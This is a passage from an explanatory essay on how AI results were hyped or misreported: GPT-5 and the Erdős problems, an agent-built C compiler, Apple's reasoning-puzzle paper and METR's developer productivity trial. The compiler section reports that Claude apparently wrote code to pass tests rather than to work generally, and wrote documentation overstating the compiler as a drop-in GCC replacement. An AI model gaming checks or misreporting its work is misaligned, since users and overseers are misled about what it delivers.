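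Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found papers that he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, called the claim embarrassing. Weil deleted his post and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised, as Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

Bubeck had also posted on 17 October that GPT-5 had "found" the solutions. He deleted the post and said people had misunderstood him, but Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, did not believe him. Bubeck was probably careless rather than deliberately deceptive, since he had publicly explained a week earlier how such a "solution" worked. Still, the mistake favored his company, where staff often own shares.

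### What the search had found

Sawhney and Sellke gave a proper account a month later, in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 had found full solutions to ten problems and useful partial results on ten more. Some of these would have been hard to find with an ordinary search engine. The solution to problem 1043 was a side remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier German paper, which GPT-5 translated and explained. The paper that settled problem 515 used different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor his problem.

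Such searches save mathematicians a lot of effort. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 before finding that somebody had solved it in 1976, in a paper with the uninformative title "On a problem of P. Erdős". Scientific American reported that in the months after October, AI tools helped mark about 100 problems as solved, mostly by finding old papers. Bloom himself called AI's ability to search the literature "already useful and impressive enough".

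Olson (2025), in the Bloomberg column *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, said the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But GPT-5 had named the papers, and Weil, not the model, presented the answers as new.

Olson's description does fit another case in the same collection. Two computer scientists asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes and got an elegant proof. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon, whom GPT-5 had not mentioned, had published the same proof nearly three years earlier.

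Olson also took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier", and a commenter on Marcus's post joked that AGI was really "Advanced General Search". But finding an old proof is very weak evidence of whether a model can produce a new one. By November GPT-5 had contributed a new idea to problem 848, and Sawhney and Sellke settled the problem by combining that idea with suggestions from three people on Bloom's site.

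Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, made a more careful skeptical judgment in the same collection, and it was a fair description of AI in November 2025. He found AI useful for small steps but thought it was not yet likely to supply the main idea for solving a difficult problem.

### The unit distance problem

On Christmas Day a Cambridge undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, announced that an AI had solved problem 333 by itself. Within hours somebody pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto had repeated OpenAI's mistake. By 4 January he and his friend Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. In May a team at Google DeepMind reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

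Some people now assumed that all of Erdős's problems were trivial and had stayed open only because nobody had tried them. Bloom disagreed, and on 16 April he published a list of ten that he considered important. Five weeks later OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had settled one of the ten.

The problem, which dates from 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each interior point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

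Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. A point well inside a large grid therefore has 16 others at a distance of exactly √65, which one can reach by going 1 step across and 8 up, or 7 across and 4 down, and so on. If the grid shrinks until √65 becomes one unit, it has about 8n pairs. Other numbers have many more such sums, and with the best choices Erdős's grids give

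n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The fraction C/log log n falls towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must approach 1 in this way for every arrangement of points.

OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a positive number that doesn't shrink as n grows. This means the conjecture is false. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

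The model had generalised Erdős's own construction, a grid whose points can be treated as numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. It replaced these numbers with more and more complicated number systems, which contain many more pairs exactly one unit apart. It used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics.

Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and published a simpler version, with their comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Six months after his cautious assessment, Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the result without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. OpenAI was more careful than in October. Sellke and Sawhney, who now work there, asked Daniel Litt, one of the nine, to check the proof.

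The nine disagreed about how much the result showed. Gowers had first misunderstood Bubeck on a video call and thought the model had *proved* the conjecture. He spent that evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea, while he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by luck. But Arul Shankar, who had read the model's reasoning, thought it showed that AI could have original and ingenious ideas.

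Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the right experts could have found the counterexample in a similar amount of time, but that nobody had a reason to bring them together to look for one. She also warned that one success doesn't show how often AI's claimed proofs are wrong.

A benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), *FrontierMath Erdős*, partly addresses that problem. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 problems still open in August for their interest and difficulty. Each model had $300 to spend per problem and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so false proofs received no credit. GPT-6 Astra scored only 3 percent, but that meant solving two problems that had no known solution. The conclusion in October 2025 that AI could only look up old proofs was shown to be wrong within three months.

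### A C compiler for $20,000

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini on 5 February 2026, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. Each agent worked in a loop, claiming a task by writing a small file, doing the work and merging the result with the other agents' work. Carlini mostly left the agents to decide what to do next.

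The finished program could compile Linux 6.9, the core of an operating system, for three processor families. It could also compile the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, and the video game *Doom*. It passed 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

In the same post, Carlini listed the compiler's limits and wrote that it was "not yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler". On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode and allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that does this. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it used GCC, the standard free compiler, for this part. The last stages of building a program also require an assembler, which converts readable instructions into binary, and a linker, which joins the pieces. Claude's versions were still buggy in February, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video.

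Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler* (2026) left out most of these limits, and its headline continued "With Zero Human Input". Carlini had written no compiler code, but he put most of his effort into the tests and feedback that kept the agents on track. When new features began breaking old ones, for example, he built a system of stricter checks. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) was more careful and warned of "key caveats" in its first paragraph. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) put the qualification in the headline. Anthropic's account of the compiler was more accurate than some of the articles about it, whereas OpenAI's own vice president had exaggerated the Erdős result.

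### "Hello world"

The first program most people write in a new language prints a greeting such as "Hello, world". *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, Anthropic's instructions for the compiler, begins with such a program. The first problem reported on the project's public page was titled "Hello world does not compile". The report was easy to joke about because the compiler could build Linux, a far more complex program.

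The fault was in how Claude's compiler found header files. A hello-world program in C begins with the line `#include <stdio.h>`, which tells the compiler to read a header describing the standard functions for input and output. That header comes with the system's C library, but it includes two more, stddef.h and stdarg.h, which normally come with the compiler. Headers usually sit in a few standard folders, but GCC keeps its copies of these two in a folder whose location varies from system to system. Claude's compiler relied on headers already installed on the machine, and if it looked in the wrong folder, it stopped with an error before it reached the line that prints the greeting.

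Users could get around this by telling the compiler where the headers were. Professional compilers can fail in the same way. Clang's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* shows Clang, a compiler widely used in industry, giving the error "'stdio.h' file not found" on a hello-world program. This happens when someone runs Clang's inner part directly, without the outer program that tells it where to look for headers.

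Claude's compiler had compiled SQLite and Redis, which also need standard headers and are far more complicated, so the failure did not show that the compiler couldn't translate simple C. It also did not contradict the claim about Linux, because Linux brings its own headers and compiling it can't expose this fault.

But the users had followed the instructions, and a C compiler should find the standard headers by itself. The failure showed that nobody had properly tested the program on other people's machines, which is one of the first things a professional team would do. It also showed that the instructions were unreliable. Claude had written all but one paragraph of them, and they described the compiler as "a drop-in GCC replacement", which Carlini had said it was not. The one paragraph written by a human recommended not using the code and warned that the rest of the documentation might be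 false.

### The stronger criticisms

The slowness of the compiled programs was a much more serious defect. Carlini reported that Claude's compiler, with all optimisations on, produced less efficient code than GCC with all optimisations off. The compiler accepts the usual optimisation settings, but they all do the same thing.

The slowdown varied widely. One user's small arithmetic program took 9.5 seconds when compiled with Claude's compiler and 2.9 with GCC at its highest setting. *CCC vs GCC*, an independent comparison, built SQLite with both compilers on identical virtual machines. The version from Claude's compiler worked correctly, but published figures put it at about 12 to more than 700 times as slow, partly because it kept moving values between the processor's fast registers and its slower memory. People choose C largely for its speed, so the slowdown alone made the compiler unsuitable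 for most practical work.

Critics also objected that existing compilers and tests had guided the agents. GCC helped most with Linux. At first all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini therefore had GCC compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and left the rest to Claude's compiler. If Linux worked, the bug wasn't in Claude's share. If it didn't, the agents could narrow down the fault by handing more files back to GCC. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

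Human compiler writers also use test suites and compare their output with GCC's, so this wasn't cheating. But most software projects have no finished equivalent that developers can use to locate mistakes file by file. A company that wants a new booking system, for example, can't swap in parts of somebody else's correct version. The compiler is therefore good evidence that agents can build large programs when a computer can check the result, as Redwood Research also found, but much weaker evidence about ordinary software.

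Carlini called the project a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access. The term normally means that the people writing the new version haven't seen the original's code. Claude had almost certainly seen the code of several compilers in training, so the description was too generous.

Chris Lattner, who created Clang, examined the compiler's code on behalf of his company, Modular. He judged it a "competent textbook implementation", the sort a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, and thought some design choices suggested that Claude had written the code to pass the tests rather than to work generally. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was still impressed overall.

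That seems the fairest verdict on the compiler itself, but Carlini had also given earlier models the same task. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big project. A few months later, Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. This comparison is better evidence of how fast agents are improving than whether the compiler could handle any one program.

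### How far each version travelled

The few available figures can't show whether the claim or the correction reached more people, because they measure different things. Marcus gave 100,000 views for Bubeck's post about the Erdős problems. Topfi shared The Decoder's correction on the forum Hacker News as *OpenAI researcher announced GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, and it received 430 points. Each point is a reader's vote, and most readers don't vote.

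Fortune covered the story on 20 October and Bloomberg on 22 October, both after Bloom had refuted the claim. Many people who don't follow AI researchers on X probably heard the claim and its correction together.

The correction was also misreported. The Decoder quoted Bloom as calling the claim a "misinterpretation" instead of a "misrepresentation", which shifts the blame from the people who made it to the people who read it. Sawhney and Sellke's explanation of what GPT-5 had done came a month later, in a long technical document, and probably reached far fewer people than either the claim or the correction.

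One Hacker News discussion of the compiler had 663 comments, while only seven people took part in the original report that it failed to compile hello world. Most people who knew about the failure must have heard of it secondhand, often without the cause. William Zhang, who built his own C compiler with an AI agent, wrote that his could handle "Hello World (which CCC allegedly fails)". Zhang's compiler relies on GCC to find headers.

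## Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" paper and the joke reply

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a paper about something AI couldn't do, and at first skeptics did most of the exaggerating about it. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer, to find out whether this working is general reasoning or mostly repeats patterns from training.

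Ordinary mathematics tests couldn't settle the question, because models may have seen the answers. People scored higher on the 2025 edition of the AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 edition, but models scored lower. This suggests that some of the 2024 problems had got into their training data. The researchers therefore chose four puzzles that they could make bigger while keeping the same rules:

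- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** In a row with one empty space, n red and n blue checkers must swap sides by sliding or jumping, without going backwards. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** A small boat must take n actors and their n agents across a river. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
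- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order and may move only the top block of a stack.

The researchers mainly compared models with and without reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could run in either mode, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek had a reasoning model, R1, and an ordinary one, V3. The researchers also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. It had to list every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

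On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as or better than the reasoning versions and wrote much less. In one example, Claude found the three-move solution for two disks and then went through it six more times. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on hard ones both versions' accuracy fell to zero. The reasoning models wrote more working as the puzzles grew, then less as they neared the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. This shortening was most pronounced in o3-mini.

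Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked "generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds" and that current methods might be reaching fundamental barriers. They acknowledged that puzzles test only a narrow part of reasoning. The title fits their results badly, because writing out the reasoning clearly improved accuracy on puzzles of medium complexity.

### "Puzzles a child can do"

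The paper's title reached more people than its qualifications did. Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved because the title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped junk. Ruben Hassid, who sells an AI tool for writing LinkedIn posts, declared that Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all", as the trade site VentureBeat reported. In the headline of *Don't be fooled* (2025), the Irish Times called AI "a long way from being able to think for itself". Futurism, in *Puzzled by Puzzles*, described models "getting stumped by simple children's games".

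Gary Marcus did the most to explain the paper to the public. More than 150,000 people read his first post about it. He adapted the post for the Guardian as *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, writing that the paper had "all but eviscerated" the idea that these models reason reliably. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, a reprint of the original post, he argued that if a billion-dollar system couldn't solve a puzzle that first-semester students routinely write programs to solve, the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI seemed "truly remote".

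A child can do the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, which takes seven moves. The models could do that too, and Claude was almost perfect at five disks, which take 31 moves. They failed at about eight disks, which take 255. They had to write each move as three numbers, without a board to look at. Marcus wrote that a bright and patient seven-year-old could solve the puzzle with practice, but he conceded in the same post that many people fail with eight disks. Apple didn't test any people, so the experiment doesn't compare the models with children.

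Marcus had a better answer to the comparison with people. He pointed out that we built computers to do long, tedious calculations without mistakes, and he wouldn't want to entrust important infrastructure to an AGI that couldn't. That is a good reason to want reliable machines, but a weaker reason to think that a model that makes mistakes in long lists can't reason, since people who make the same mistakes can reason.

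Some enthusiasts attacked the researchers instead of the experiment, saying an intern had written the paper. Parshin Shojaee was an intern, but she was joint lead author with Iman Mirzadeh, who has a doctorate, and the paper had four other authors. Others suspected Apple of talking the technology down because it was behind its rivals in AI and about to hold its annual developers' conference. Apple may have had that motive, but anybody could check the results by rerunning the puzzles.

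### Whether the answers would fit

The most popular technical objection was that the models had run out of output space. A pseudonymous critic on X wrote that every model would score zero above 13 disks "simply because they cannot output that much". Readers can check this by assuming about ten tokens per move and counting the complete list of moves twice, because Apple's instructions required it in both the working and the answer.

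| Disks | Moves | Tokens, listed once | Tokens, listed twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 620 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 655,340 |

With 64,000 tokens, a model could list the moves for 12 disks once, but not for 13. At 15 disks the list would be five times too long, so a score of zero there is no evidence about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this argument and removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks when they revised the paper in November 2025. By this estimate, they should have removed the 12-disk puzzle as well, because a model that followed the instructions would have needed more than 64,000 tokens.

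But the models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks, and listing the moves for eight disks twice takes only about 8 percent of the token limit. Marcus made this point within days in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, calling the objection a "partial truth" that didn't explain the overall pattern. The other puzzles support his point even more strongly. Models collapsed on Checker Jumping with four checkers a side, which takes 24 moves, or a few hundred tokens.

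Another explanation is that small errors accumulate. A model that occasionally writes a wrong number has more chances to do so in a longer list. The Tower of Hanoi makes this testable because solving eight disks is like solving seven twice. The solver moves the top seven disks to the spare peg in 127 moves, moves the largest disk, and then moves the seven back on top of it in another 127. If errors accumulated at a steady rate, a model that succeeded with seven disks 80 percent of the time would succeed with eight about 64 percent of the time (0.8²). According to Marcus, Claude succeeded just under 80 percent of the time with seven and almost never with eight.

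The models also made mistakes earlier than the length limit or a constant error rate would explain. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50, while they were still moving the top seven. Claude could often solve the puzzle when it had only seven disks, so something else changed when the puzzle got bigger.

Critics had also blamed the collapse on the way models normally choose each token, partly at random from the likely ones. For the revised paper, the researchers reran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness switched off. It did slightly worse, solving none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2 percent when the randomness was on. The test covered only one model, but it makes random slips an unlikely cause of the collapse.

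Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, warned in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* against drawing large conclusions from Apple's paper, one of a long series about the limits of language models. According to The Decoder, he thought the models' working got shorter because they recognised that they would make mistakes in thousands of steps and looked for another way, which would be "evidence of good judgment". That may well be what happened at 15 disks. It could even explain the early mistakes at eight, if the models tried a shortcut instead of working through every move. It can't explain failures on puzzles that take a dozen moves, where a shortcut would save nothing.

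### Giving the models the recipe

Mirzadeh told Marcus that solving the Tower of Hanoi wasn't the main point. The researchers had also given models the complete method for solving it, so the models only had to follow it, but their accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. Many skeptics considered this the most damaging result.

Giving the models the method shouldn't be expected to help if they already knew it, so the lack of improvement would be less damaging. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for programming students, and Claude recited the method unprompted in the two-disk example. The experiment does show that the models' difficulty was in carrying out the steps, which is a real weakness but a narrower one than being unable to reason.

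Shojaee and colleagues answered this objection in the revised paper by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar. The recipe made no meaningful difference there either. But the recipe they printed is a search in which the model tries each possible move in turn and backs up when it gets stuck, so the model still has to discover the solution. Carrying out the search by hand could take many more steps than the solution itself. The second experiment therefore tested something different from the first and didn't remove the doubt about it.

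### Crossings that nobody can make

The worst mistake in "The Illusion of Thinking" was marking models wrong for not solving River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. The boat held two people when there were two or three pairs of actors and agents, and three people when there were more pairs. With a three-person boat, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs.

The puzzles with more than five pairs were impossible, so even a perfect solver would have scored zero on them. A model that correctly said so would have got the same mark as one that wrote nonsense. That part of the accuracy curve therefore contained no information about the models, though it looked like further proof of a collapse. It also means nobody at Apple had run a simple program to check that the puzzles could be solved.

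The researchers dropped these puzzles in the revision. They explained that with six pairs the best boat size becomes four, which "fundamentally changes the problem structure" and makes the puzzle less suitable for testing planning. They didn't say in that explanation that the old puzzles had been impossible.

The models also failed on puzzles that can be solved. Sukhareva, in *On Illusion of Thinking*, called the impossible puzzles the Apple paper's biggest weakness but noted that accuracy had already crashed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Claude typically broke the rules by about the fourth move. Apple's researchers suspected that examples with more than two pairs are rare on the web.

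Claude could fail with two pairs as well. In an example from the paper's appendix, it raised several false alarms about broken rules, then overlooked a real violation, wrote "Perfect!" and gave a wrong answer. (The researchers' note on the violation puts it on the wrong bank of the river.) Apple's instructions had illustrated the answer format with a correct solution to this same puzzle, so Claude had already been given the answer. Neither a length limit nor an impossible puzzle can explain that failure, and it is better evidence of poor reasoning than anything in the Tower of Hanoi results.

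### A joke with Claude as first author

A reply titled "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" appeared within days of the paper. Its first author was listed as "C. Opus, Anthropic", meaning the model Claude Opus 4. The second was Alex Lawsen, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation. The reply argued that Apple had mistaken limits on output for limits on reasoning, had marked models as failing when puzzles were impossible to solve, and would have got much better results by asking for a program instead of a list of moves.

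Lawsen meant the reply as a joke, but many people took it for the refutation they had been waiting for. He thought the first author's name would make the joke fairly clear, according to a post on X that a commenter on Sukhareva's article quoted.

- On 13 June 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple’s LLM ‘reasoning collapse’ study* (2025) called it a "detailed rebuttal".
- VentureBeat presented it as a serious paper and reported that changing the format of the answer had "eliminated the collapse entirely".
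- RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* first attributed it to Anthropic as a company. The site later added a correction but kept a garbled account in which Apple's impossible puzzle involved six people. The impossible puzzles started at six *pairs*; three pairs can cross.
- On 16 June Fudzilla (2025) credited it to "a top boffin".

A third paper followed, with another "Illusion of" in its title. Its abstract, reproduced in Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025), called the joke reply "a compelling critique".

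Lawsen explained himself in an essay. The Decoder quotes him as saying that going viral was "kind of scary" and reports that he described the reply as full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes the essay, in which Lawsen says he realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that reviewers regularly see conference submissions of about the same quality, so that his "obvious satire" looked like the real thing.

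The joke reply to "The Illusion of Thinking" contained correct arguments. River Crossing with six or more pairs was impossible, solutions to the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles couldn't fit within the models' output limit, and Apple's automatic marking couldn't distinguish a model that stopped deliberately from one that couldn't solve the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues later removed both sets of puzzles.

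The reply's other arguments were much worse. It attributed the collapse at eight disks to the length limit, but by its own estimate of about five tokens a move, the solution takes only 1,275 tokens, or 2 percent of the limit. It also suggested that errors would accumulate even if a model got each token right 99.99 percent of the time. Sukhareva pointed out that there was no evidence for this figure. Even if the figure were right, it wouldn't explain the collapse, because a model that accurate would write 1,275 tokens without a mistake 88 percent of the time (0.9999^1275).

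The claim that models knowingly stopped early rested on a single screenshot from X. In it, a model working on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". 9to5Mac changed this to stopping "to save tokens", which made the model seem more aware of its limit than it was. The person who posted the screenshot didn't think this explained the whole fall in accuracy.

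In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called the enthusiasts who were still circulating the joke "pathetic" and dismissed the remaining criticism as nitpicking. He was right about the joke's main claim. But he never mentioned the objection about the impossible crossings in his seven replies or his five updates, although it was correct and Apple later dropped those puzzles. Enthusiasts had accepted a bad paper because of its conclusion. Marcus then let the paper's flaws count against a correct point that others had also made.

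### Tools and newer models

The joke reply's last argument was that models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks if asked for a short program that prints the moves. According to 9to5Mac, Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's o3 all wrote such programs correctly. Chan made a more serious version of the argument, asking why anyone should judge a language model alone when people use it in systems that can run code.

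Shojaee and colleagues replied that they were testing reasoning, not whether a system could get the answer. They compared the models to students who complain about doing integration by hand because software can do it, a comparison Marcus had used in June. The reply has some merit, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are widely available online and a model that writes one may only be reproducing it from its training data. Sukhareva made the same objection.

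Yet the headlines were about whether AI could think and whether AGI was near, not about unaided language models, and for those questions Chan was right to count the whole system. Someone who has to write a program to multiply two ten-digit numbers isn't a bad programmer. Marcus accepted that code solved some of the puzzles and claimed this as a victory for combining neural networks with symbolic tools, which he had long recommended. If a coding agent is such a combination, then the agents that vindicated him are the same ones that excited enthusiasts, and the Apple result is no argument against them.

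The first reports about better models were anecdotal. Marcus had seen a report that o3-pro, a stronger OpenAI model, could solve at least one of the puzzles some of the time. One reader reported under the reprint of his essay that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, and another reported that a model had managed nine. The first reader also received code with the solution and the second received an animation, so both models may have run a program. A single success also can't be compared with Apple's success rates over 25 attempts.

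Marcus thought bigger models would only move the point of failure. A model that solved the puzzle with six disks gave "the illusion of mastery" and then collapsed at eight, and nobody could have predicted from the smaller puzzle where it would fail. This is the paper's most useful lesson, and it applies beyond puzzles. A company that tests an AI on small cases and then trusts it with large ones is guessing, unless it can check the results.

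Later results have undercut his broader conclusion. In June 2025 he approvingly quoted a software engineer who called language models "decent solvers of already solved problems", and he cited a new benchmark of hard programming problems on which models scored zero. Eleven months later, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an argument that nobody had published, and in September 2026 the company's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A long proof, like a list of puzzle moves, fails if one essential step is wrong, so models that can produce such proofs have overcome or worked around whatever stopped Claude 3.7 on an 11-move puzzle.

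Those results don't contradict Apple's measurements. The models were different, a lab can discard failed proofs before it publishes a good one, and the Navier–Stokes agents didn't have to write out 255 moves one by one. The paper still supports the claim that the reasoning models of early 2025, working without tools, were unreliable at carrying out exact steps and failed suddenly as puzzles grew. It never had the evidence for a fundamental barrier, because it tested only a handful of models from one period, and newer ones were months away.

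## The study that found AI slowed programmers down

A month after Apple's paper, skeptics got a much better study to cite. It came from METR, the organization behind the time-horizon chart that enthusiasts like to quote. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, though they thought it had made them faster.

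Earlier studies had mostly found large gains, but under easier conditions. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could, and those using the AI assistant GitHub Copilot finished 56 percent faster. The task required no knowledge of an existing project, and the model's training data probably included many such servers. Other experiments took place in real companies but counted output. Three of them, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm, found a 26 percent rise in completed tasks, according to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026). These tasks were pull requests, and developers with AI may split the same work into more of them. METR wanted to measure real work without that problem.

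### How the trial worked

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, split into tasks of two hours or less, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

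Because the developers listed their tasks before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one, AI couldn't change what counted as a task. Every developer did some tasks with AI allowed and some without, so the result didn't depend on one group having faster programmers than the other.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported their own hours, including time spent on changes reviewers requested. METR paid them $150 an hour.

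The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The AI tasks took 34 percent longer on average, but by chance they were also slightly harder, judging by the developers' estimates. After METR corrected for this, the slowdown was 19 percent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

That interval only just excludes zero, so the trial is moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down. It is much stronger evidence against the large speedup that the developers and outside experts had expected. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the developers expected to need about 46 minutes with it, and the economists and machine-learning experts METR surveyed expected about 37. It took 71 minutes, though after the trial the developers believed it had taken 48.

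The programmers misjudged how AI affected the time their tasks took, but they could usually tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

METR's staff reviewed 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up. They spent the rest writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's work and, somewhat more often than without AI, doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and 56 percent of the developers said they often had to make major changes to its code.

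Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked information that nobody had written down. One developer described a line of code that had to stay for compatibility with older versions in an unusual case, and explained that the model didn't have that information.

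The simplest explanation for why people didn't switch the AI off, though they were free to, is that they thought it was helping. Some also found work with AI less tiring, so they may have given up speed for comfort without noticing. Nate Rush, a METR researcher, told Davison in the IBM article *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial "does not fully speak to" why felt and measured speed differed.

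METR expected people to overgeneralise and printed a list of conclusions that its result did not support. All of the following could be true even if the 19 percent is exactly right:

- AI already speeds up many or most software developers.
- AI speeds up people in other kinds of work.
- AI will soon speed up developers in this very setting.
- Better ways of using the models of early 2025 would have produced a speedup in this setting.
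- Developers with much more experience of AI tools would be faster with them.
- Some of these 16 developers were faster with AI.

### From 16 developers to the whole economy

The first reports were mostly accurate. On 10 July, Reuters (2025) wrote that AI slowed down "some experienced software developers" when they worked in code they knew well. Gary Marcus called the study "shocking" in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* (2025), but he added the condition "IF this is a general, replicable finding" (his capitals) and quoted METR's caveats at length. He was much more careful than he had been about Apple's puzzles a month earlier.

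Headlines left out the study's limits. The Register's headline applied the result to developers in general, and a university blog borrowed it for a post titled *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster*. The blogger wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft to see the paper in their news feeds, as an answer to companies hoping to cut staff because of AI hype. Fortune said that the research challenged "the dominant narrative" of AI making workplaces more efficient, although METR had studied only programmers.

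In September, The Atlantic's *Just How Bad Would an AI Bubble Be?* (2025) opened with the trial. The article argued that the promise of productivity gains was propping up the entire American economy and that these gains seemed "very far from materializing". It reasoned that if AI doesn't help even in coding, its best field, it is unlikely to help elsewhere. But METR had studied one of the hardest parts of that field for AI, expert maintainers working on code they knew well, and had said that small new projects might see substantial speedups.

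Some accounts also got the study's design wrong. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter that many software engineers read, said in *Cursor makes developers less effective?* that METR had given AI tools to some developers and not to others. That experiment would have been much weaker, because with eight people in each group, two or three slow programmers in the AI group could have produced the whole difference.

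The number then outlived the tools. Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), whose title says that writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19 percent, reported the result as news on 24 July 2026, more than a year after METR had finished collecting the data. (The arithmetic is off as well. Someone who takes 1.19 times as long works at 1/1.19, or 84 percent, of the old speed, which is a fall of 16 percent.)

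### Objections and METR's answers

METR randomised tasks, and 246 tasks are enough to rule out the expected speedup for the sixteen developers in the study. Many critics objected only that sixteen is a small number. The small sample is a better reason to doubt that the result applies to other developers, and METR agreed.

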